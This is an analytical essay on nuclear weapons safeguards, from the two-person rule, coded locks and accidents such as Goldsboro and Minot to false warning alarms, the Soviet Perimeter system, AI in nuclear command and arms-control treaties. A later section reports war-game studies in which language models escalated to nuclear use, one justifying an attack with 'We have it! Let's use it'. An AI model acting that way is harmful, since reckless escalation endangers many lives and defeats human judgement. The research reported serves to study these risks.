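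The demand for readiness made separate custody impractical. Strategic Air Command wanted bombers that could attack at once, and nobody can insert a capsule into a missile in flight (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). New weapons were therefore built with their nuclear material sealed inside, so crews now had complete bombs.

### Two people and one display

By 1959 Strategic Air Command had a "Two-Man Policy". In October 1961 a Sandia report recommended that nobody have access to a nuclear weapon alone, according to the National Security Archive. Under the current two-person rule, each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Missile crews must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Bombers gained an extra cockpit switch, so that a second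 crew member had to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.

The two-person rule protects best when the two people fail independently. Suppose each misses a dangerous error once in 1,000 checks. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same error once in a million checks (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose they both rely on one display, and once in 10,000 checks it is wrong in a way that neither can detect. They fail together whenever the display is wrong, and also when both make a mistake with a correct display. The combined probability is 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about once in 9,900 checks, roughly 100 times as often as if they had failed independently.

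| Who checks | A dangerous error gets through about |
|---|---|
| One person, with a display that is never wrong | once in 1,000 |
| Two people, with displays that are never wrong | once in 1,000,000 |
| Two people who trust the same fallible display | once in 9,900 |
| Three people who trust the same fallible display | once in 10,000 |
| Two people with separate fallible displays | once in 830,000 |
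| Two people, one of them asleep half the time | once in 2,000 |

Adding a third person barely helps, while adding a second display restores most of the protection. The sleeping partner in the last row is realistic. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty "all along" and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

### Screening the crews

Requiring a second person adds little protection if that person is disturbed, incompetent or willing to join a plot. Before letting people work with nuclear weapons, the armed forces therefore investigate their backgrounds, assess their health, read their personnel files, check their qualifications and interview them. An official then decides whether each person is reliable, and the reviews continue for as long as that person holds the job.

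Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that this programme has had lapses but is sound in principle. He thinks armed forces should also vet the people who run sensitive AI systems. This seems a sensible protection against sabotage, but officials who screen for loyalty may also remove people who would question a wrongful order, as the Air Force did with Harold Hering.

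### Locks with codes

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them assigned to allied aircraft and missiles. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later called permissive action links, for all of the weapons assigned to NATO. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated the cost at about $23 million.

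Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from using the weapons without orders in a crisis. But he warned that anyone who captured a weapon might find a way around its lock. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself if tampered with.

Whoever has the code can open the lock. Wiesner told Kennedy that commanders at any level could hold the combination, and that in an emergency they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready, and as poorly controlled, as it had been without a lock. One early design split a four-digit code evenly between two custodians, which left a custodian who wanted to use the weapon alone with only 100 combinations to try.

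The armed services opposed the locks because a code that arrived late, or not at all, could leave them unable to use their weapons. Blair said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the United States' Minuteman missiles, which had a separate system of launch codes, was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The services' opposition to the locks makes his account easier to believe. In 2014, however, the military told Congress that such a code "has never been used", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

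Blair replied with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual alone is weak evidence, since the switches might have been left at zero until a real code arrived, but the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the underground launch centres, so the code must have been there before.

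Blair is therefore probably right about the zeros, and the command's history supports his more important point that crews did not need a code from outside. The command changed the system to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one crew member sleep on duty. From then on, the unlock code came with the launch order, which compensated for relaxing the two-person rule.

### Goldsboro and Thule

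Codes and keys offer little protection in a plane crash. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Crews normally began arming such a bomb by pulling a cord in the cockpit that removed its safety pins. As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled the pins from one of the bombs. The bomb's generator supplied power, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. It did not explode because one switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

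Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, later counted four safety mechanisms on one of the Goldsboro bombs. One did not work in the air and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The fourth was a switch, and Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film in which engineers say that switches of this type had operated by accident in more than 30 other incidents. On the other Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts.

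The last switch worked, but four barriers offer much less protection than multiplying their odds of failure suggests if one crash can disable several of them. The cord also shows the conflict in the always/never rule, because it was meant to help the crew arm the bomb and it helped arm the bomb by accident in the crash. The Air Force was already removing these cords when the bomber broke up.

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four bombs and spread radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned a decade earlier that sealed weapons could scatter plutonium in this way. Crews spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and water. The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, which removed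 the danger of such flights more reliably than another switch could have.

### One in a million

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Current American standards set almost the same limits and count any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a detonation.

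| Situation | Highest chance allowed |
|---|---|
| Normal storage, handling and flight, before the signals that arm the weapon | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| A crash, fire, lightning strike or other accident, before the enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million |

Sandia's engineers developed three principles for meeting these limits.

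*Isolation* means putting the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out electricity. The barrier must still let the right signals in, so designers add tough switches called stronglinks.

*Incompatibility* means that a stronglink opens only for a signal that an accident, such as a lightning strike or a short circuit, is very unlikely to produce. The signal is a complex pattern of long and short pulses, and a wrong pattern locks the stronglink in its safe position. The pattern that indicates human intent is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. A second stronglink usually opens only after sensors detect the expected flight path.

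*Inoperability* means that damage leaves the weapon unable to explode. A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so designers include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler that melts long before the steel around it.

Two independent stronglinks that each fail once in 1,000 times together meet the one-in-a-million limit. Testing them is also more practical, because engineers need only about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a device fails no more than once in 1,000 times. Showing the same for one in a million would take about three million such tests, far more than the number of weapons anyone would build. But testing two devices separately does not show that they will fail independently in the same fire, so engineers also have to study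 how one event could defeat both.

### A dropped socket and six missing warheads

On the evening of 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. It fell about 80 feet and punctured a fuel tank, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. The fuel vapour exploded about eight and a half hours later, killing one airman and injuring 21 others, according to the Pentagon's account in The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*. The warhead did not detonate. The safeguards against a nuclear explosion held, but they did not protect the people working around the missile from its several tons of explosive fuel.

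On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that were supposed to be unarmed, but six of them had nuclear warheads. Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off but did not follow the procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The last person who could have caught the mistake inspected only the rack with the unarmed missiles, not the other one.

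The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next morning. According to the US Air Force timeline, it landed at 11:23 and nobody recognised the nuclear warheads until after 20:30. The people responsible for guarding them had not known where the six weapons were for more than a day.

If each of the four checks had failed independently once in 100 times, all four would have failed together once in 100 million. A common cause, such as a routine in which each group assumed another had checked, better explains the failures at Minot. The Defense Science Board (2007) treated the causes as systemic and made 16 recommendations. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force speaker says the Minuteman system has "no single points of failure". Even if that is true of the equipment, several safeguards can fail for the same reason.

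### Sagan's argument and the record

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complex organisations tend to defeat their own safeguards. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose many parts affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways. Sagan added that organisations have conflicting goals and hide mistakes to avoid blame. Extra safeguards can make a system harder to understand, and people may take less care because they expect others to catch their errors.

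The bomber crash near Thule is one of Sagan's best examples of how an extra check can create a new way for a false alarm to happen. The bomber was on a mission to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. If the bomber had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the crew would have gone silent together, and commanders might have concluded that a war had started.

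Other researchers reply that some organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, run dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. They credit training, backup systems and a habit of learning from small mistakes. Their argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because no accident with one has ever caused a nuclear explosion.

Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 50% risk of one, the chance of none in 32 would be 0.5^32, or about one in four billion, so the risk must have been much lower. But if the risk had been 5% each time, the chance of avoiding an explosion by luck would still be 0.95^32, or about 19%. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the risk per accident was one in 20 or one in a million. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because some of the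 32 accidents involved bombs that had no nuclear capsule and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

A review by Sandia found that nobody could calculate how unsafe some nuclear weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials in the 1970s put too much weight on the fact that no accidental detonation had happened, and so decided they could "do more studies" and improve the weapons gradually.

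The National Security Archive's account of what followed supports Sagan. In 1974 Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification. The response was "mostly delaying actions". When engineers showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, some took it as criticism of how they managed the stockpile and reacted angrily. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the peacetime loading of one troubling missile onto alert bombers, after Congress took an interest and the *Washington Post* reported the problem.

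Sagan seems right about how safeguards fail. But engineers inside the same organisation found the faults and kept pressing for repairs, and many weapons became safer. The repairs probably would have come more slowly if nobody outside had been able to demand them.

### The president's order

These safeguards do not protect against a wrongful order from the president, who has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. The always/never rule requires the weapons to work even then. If a president orders an unprovoked attack on a city, the codes are genuine, two officers turn their keys, the stronglinks receive the right pattern, and the weapons work as designed.

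Some of the officers might refuse. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the armed forces do not have to follow an unlawful nuclear order. When asked what would happen if a commander objected, he said he did not know. Crews lower down can usually check only that an order is authentic.

The two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, but the US president can order the use of the whole arsenal alone. The obvious remedy is to extend the rule to the president's decision to use them. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should certify that the order was authentic and the attorney general that it was lawful. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would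 forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

Opponents worry about the "always" half of the rule. Suppose that during a surprise attack the president and the second official each independently have a 90% chance of being alive and reachable. The chance of reaching both is 81%, so an enemy would have a better chance of preventing retaliation. Naming deputies for the second official would reduce this problem, as the presidential line of succession already does for the president. Opponents also say that allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first would trust that threat less if another official could block a launch. That would be a real drawback, although an ally might also prefer that no single unstable person could start a nuclear war on its behalf.

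The second official's independence matters as well. A president can dismiss a defense secretary who refuses and ask an acting replacement instead. The speaker of the House would be harder to remove but would probably know less about the crisis, and might refuse for partisan reasons. Any second official could also wrongly block a justified order.

The case for a second vote is strongest when no attack on the United States or its allies is under way, because there is usually time for a second person to consider the order. It is much weaker when missiles may arrive within minutes. A law that required a second vote only for first use would depend on knowing whether an attack had begun. A second official could still stop a president who had become irrational, but would offer little protection against a false alarm if both relied on the same warning system.

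## How people were kept between warning computers and nuclear launch

A missile-warning system has more in common with targeting software than with a lock on a bomb, because sensors and computers report that missiles are on the way and a person decides what to do. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings up the chain of command and orders back down. American and Soviet officers worked with such systems for decades before anyone proposed adding machine learning, and several times their screens showed a nuclear attack that was not happening.

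### From the sensor to the president

Heat-detecting satellites usually give the first sign of a launch, because a missile's engines burn brightly for the first few minutes. Radars at sites such as Clear, in Alaska, detect the missile or its warheads later, when they rise above the horizon. Hays describes a requirement called dual phenomenology, under which a warning must come from several independent sources. Satellites and radars detect different physical effects, so the same thing will seldom cause a false alarm in both. For example, sunlight on high clouds, which probably caused Petrov's false alarm, can resemble a rocket flame in satellite data but doesn't produce a radar signal like a warhead's.

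Suppose satellites and radars each raise ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the alarms are unrelated, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm will overlap about once every 260 years. But false data in a computer that handles both kinds of report can make the satellites and radars seem to agree at any time.

Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, assess each warning. More senior people then join through a series of conference calls, the first of which deal only with the sensor data. If the signs of a launch grow firmer, officials hold a missile attack conference to consider how to respond. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him and chooses from a set of prepared options. Officials in a final conference oversee the sending of the orders.

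Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. The table shows how quickly the steps can use up that time, based on rough assumptions about how long each step takes.

| Minutes after launch | Missile that lands after 30 minutes | Submarine missile that lands after 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
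| Radar confirms it | 12 | 4 |
| Officers finish their assessment | 14 | 6 |
| Staff have reached and briefed the president | 18 | 10 |
| Latest time for an order that gets land-based missiles away | 25 | 7 |
| Time left to decide | 7 minutes | None |

The deadline exists because the enemy knows where the silos for land-based missiles are, while submarines at sea can fire hours later. According to Hays, the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on a confirmed warning, after the first explosions, or only after the whole attack, and its plans include elements of all three. A president willing to wait would have much more than seven minutes, but might lose the missiles in the silos.

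### A training tape and a 46-cent chip

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack, as did screens at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its back-up command centre. Data from a training tape had got into the live warning computer, and the attack looked realistic because planners had designed it.

Officers at NORAD checked with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a launch, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, missile crews had gone on higher alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. The officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

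On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called NORAD and learned that no sensor had reported anything. The display cleared and then showed a new attack, while the Pentagon's screens showed different numbers. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent chip.

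NORAD's computer tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Routine error checking would have caught this, but NORAD's messages did not have it. NORAD later added such checks and moved its testing to a separate site so that exercise data could no longer reach the live system.

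One false alarm nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed the training tape, although the date of the calls is uncertain.

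The officers who caught these errors had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part. They also had practice at assessing possible threats. In a Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 times in the 18 months to the end of June 1980 when officers conferred about a possible threat, and none of the threats was real.

It also helped that nobody was expecting a war. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms will be real. In a grave crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, and the same alarm would be real about 91% of the time. The officers' success in 1979 and 1980 is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught the same faults during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

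### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, who managed computer systems at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in 1984 over launching on warning, and went to court again later in the decade. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Johnson argued that if missiles had to leave within minutes of a warning, neither Congress nor the president could really decide anything. In his view, the government had in effect handed the power to start a nuclear war to computers, which were bound to make mistakes.

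Federal courts dismissed his claims without deciding whether he was right about the computers. They treated the matter as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches and that judges have no legal standard for answering. Their reluctance is understandable, since a trial would have depended on secret war plans, and the ability to launch on warning does not prove that a president would have to do it. But the courts are unlikely to help people who think a warning system leaves too little time for judgement, so those people have to persuade Congress or the president.

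### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found a way to give its leaders more time. Its engineers designed a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him. On their account it worked like this:

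1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. In peacetime it could not start a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
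5. The crew could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without a crew and that the leadership rejected it. This left the leaders to decide whether to switch the system on and the crew to decide whether to launch. The leaders could think about their choice, but the crew would have had a much poorer basis for theirs, because they would have been cut off from their commanders and would have known little beyond what their instruments showed. Nobody knows whether they would have held back.

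Yarynich had a good argument that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who is sure that somebody will retaliate after his death does not have to launch on a doubtful warning. The system also had to detect explosions, so a reflection off clouds could not have set it off. But if it was switched on, a single nuclear accident near a command post might have met both of its conditions by causing an explosion and cutting communications. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

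In 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build something similar with artificial intelligence. Their system would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was trying to spread AI through the armed forces, said publicly that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

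### Where AI would come in

Most current proposals for using AI concern the work that comes before a launch decision. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer decide on a launch, which is slightly too strong because Lowther and McGiffin came close to proposing it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

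A month earlier, 30 specialists had met in Washington to discuss where AI might fit in nuclear command and control. Their conclusions appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

| Use | What the software would do | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict which parts are about to fail | Low risk, and probably helpful |
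| Early warning | Merge streams of sensor data by fixed rules | Low risk, but higher with generative AI |
| Communications | Check that a message and its sender are genuine | Useful, but riskier with generative AI |
| War planning | Help to draw up the president's options | Higher risk |
| Decision support | Predict how an enemy will behave | Higher risk |

The low rating for early warning is hard to accept, because the alarms of 1979 and 1980 both started in simple computers that handled warning data. The rating also fits poorly with another of the workshop's conclusions, that AI is most worrying when its output supports a fast decision and nobody has time to check it.

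Participants understood that the United States already used rule-based AI to merge early-warning data. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as AI. Shanahan worries more about the many peripheral systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and the other networks that feed or could feed them are harder to count.

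### How a person in the loop can be misled

Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the president. A human is formally in the loop because the president decides, but his only information comes from the software, so he can hardly disagree with it. Johnson made a similar argument in the 1980s.

Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have taken the training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so only someone who could look beyond those data would realise it was false. That is right if the AI received its data through the computer running the tape. An AI with its own connection to the radars would have found them quiet, as the officers did.

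Merging the data can also hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, but radars that should also detect it do not. Software that combines the two into one score might show the president "attack, 70% likely". If he saw the two reports side by side, he would know the radars had not confirmed the launch, and his officers could ask why. The problem may grow as the Pentagon adds larger numbers of cheaper satellites. Hays points out that these have not gone through the same strict certification as current nuclear warning satellites, and asks how much weight their data should get.

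Some of the most influential software may be used far from the sensors. Shanahan's examples are image recognition in Project Maven and language models that help staff analyse a problem. Suppose Russia moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases during an exercise that it announced weeks ago. A language model summarises 40 intelligence reports on the movement and leaves out the announcement. An analyst uses the summary in a briefing, and officials put the chance of an attack tonight at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If a false alarm then comes in, they will think it is about 91% likely to be real, when the right figure is about 1%. The warning system has worked as well as usual, and nobody in the conference knows that a language model was involved.

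Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would not by itself restore the missing sentence about the exercise. Analysts would also need to keep the original reports attached and have somebody read the most important ones.

AI might give a president more time. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. If software cut the officers' assessment from two minutes to ten seconds, the president in the earlier table would have nearly nine minutes instead of seven. But some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared the opposite, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. Commanders who use AI to find targets seem to have used much of the time they saved to attack more targets.

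Governments can also gain time without AI. The workshop's report recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler technology and with changes in doctrine or organisation. Lin's example is getting rid of missiles in silos, which would leave nothing that had to be launched on warning. He does not say whether the United States should do this, and supporters of the idea would have to answer the argument that silos force an enemy to use many warheads to attack them. But removing the missiles would probably do more than better software to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm.

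AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide on a nuclear launch even if nobody put it into a nuclear system. Both Lin and Shanahan worry about AI that can find submarines. A country that feared losing its submarines would have less reason to wait and see whether a doubtful warning was real. Lin also describes an AI with authority to attack satellites during a conventional war. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the country that lost them might think a nuclear strike was coming.

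### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first large tests of what language models do when they play the leaders themselves. Eight copies of a model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once generated "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

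These models are several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a similar test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also made some actions turn out more severe than the model had chosen, to simulate accidents.

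At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Most of this was limited battlefield use, and all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a major concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a known deadline was near.

The 95% figure comes from war games and may not predict how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Payne wrote scenarios in which both sides had a great deal to lose by backing down, and the models may have treated them as games to win. Twenty-one games with three models are also too few to separate the effect of the models from that of the scenarios and instructions. People playing the same games would provide a comparison. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, found that officials and experts who played American war games during the Cold War were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons,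 but they played under different rules.

No one plans to give a language model the president's role, so it would be more useful to test models as advisers. Researchers could give experienced officers a false warning like the one in 1979, with a model's summary for half of them and the separate sensor reports for the rest. They could then count how many in each group ask to check with the radar sites. The deadline effect is still worth taking seriously, since real nuclear warnings come with deadlines, and models may also write more aggressive analysis when their instructions mention a deadline.

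### What governments have promised

All five long-established nuclear powers except Russia have stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. American lawmakers and the UN General Assembly have also produced texts on the subject.

| Text | Main wording | Force | Does it cover warning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | US policy, which a president can change | Probably, because warnings inform decisions |
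| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action | Political statement | Probably, though it does not mention AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as China reported it | Non-binding | No |
| US defence act for 2025, passed in December 2024 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statement of policy in a law | Not clearly. It mentions weapons, the checking of orders, and "positive human actions in execution" |
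| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Calls for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation, which the United States and Russia voted against | Yes, as part of the command system |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | No AI in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Binding if Congress passes it | No |

Lin thinks it unclear whether promises to keep humans in the loop extend to the assessment of early warnings. He is right about most of the texts, but the most demanding part of the American policy is its promise to keep humans in the loop for "informing" the president's decision, a word General Cotton repeated in his 2025 testimony. It is hard to see how informing that decision could exclude telling the president that missiles were coming. On that reading, the fully automated chain that Lin imagines would break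 American policy even though the president made the final choice.

Governments have been cautious about putting this wording into broader agreements. According to Shanahan, the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI asked governments to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

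Biden and Xi's promise is narrower, but it was useful because China had not said as much before. It did not require either leader to give up anything he was known to want. The workshop's participants also noted that there was no agreed account of what human control means in practice. Governments could make the promise more concrete by committing that the president will see satellite and radar reports separately, that a named officer will have contacted the sensor sites, and that no exercise data can reach a live system. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that these details would matter more than another general statement.

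The Senate committee's ban would be the firmest rule in the table. Liang traces it to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. It would clearly forbid an automatic system that launched missiles without a crew. A system like Perimeter might still be lawful, because people in a bunker would make the last decision. Software that recommended a launch to the president or chose the targets might also be lawful. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 that would have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that part.

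The committee's bill, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also prohibits reducing the number of American intercontinental missiles, which are kept in silos. If both provisions became law, a computer could not order a launch, but a president might still feel compelled to fire those missiles within minutes of a computer's warning.

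## Whether states can bind one another by treaty

An American law against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not bind Russia or China, and a later Congress could repeal it. A treaty can bind several states at once. It also gives foreign governments grounds to object to a state's wrongful order, even if everyone in that state's chain of command obeys it.

No police force makes governments keep treaties. They comply because they gain from the other side's restraint, fear its response if they cheat, or care about their reputation. Treaties therefore depend heavily on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying.

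### Six earlier agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no body to inspect for violations. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian network of institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the real cause only in 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

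In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its officials argued that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Their argument had some merit, because a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its parties to declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors visit them and watch the weapons being destroyed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors could account for the chemicals Syria declared much more easily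 than they could find those it had hidden. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine several times.

Blinding lasers are the usual example of a weapon banned before armies came to depend on it. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons, prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had already offered one for sale. No inspectors check compliance, but there is no good evidence that any army has used such lasers widely since. The ban took little away from armies, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Negotiators did not ban the lasers that armies valued, such as rangefinders, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

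Landmines were harder to give up because armies owned tens of millions of them. CCW talks produced only partial limits in 1996, so Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. They could do so without violating the treaty, which normally lets a party leave six months after giving notice.

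New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile, and their hosts had to show them how many warheads it carried. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The inspections had worked for nine years, but the two governments no longer cooperated enough to carry them out.

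The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other, but did not limit weapons. The ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, give notice of dangerous exercises, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

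### Why some agreements held

Four conditions seem to explain most of these results. An agreement is more likely to hold if the weapon or practice has little military value, if cheating is easy to see, if the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, and if a state that breaks the agreement can expect the same treatment in return.

| Agreement | Value of what states gave up | Can others see cheating? | Is the line clear? | Fear of reprisal |
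|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Hardly | Blurred by defensive research | Weak, since attacks can be hard to trace |
| Chemical weapons | Low against well-protected troops | Yes at declared sites | Clear for use, less so for production | Strong between equals, weak against rebels |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Mostly only after use | Fairly clear | Strong |
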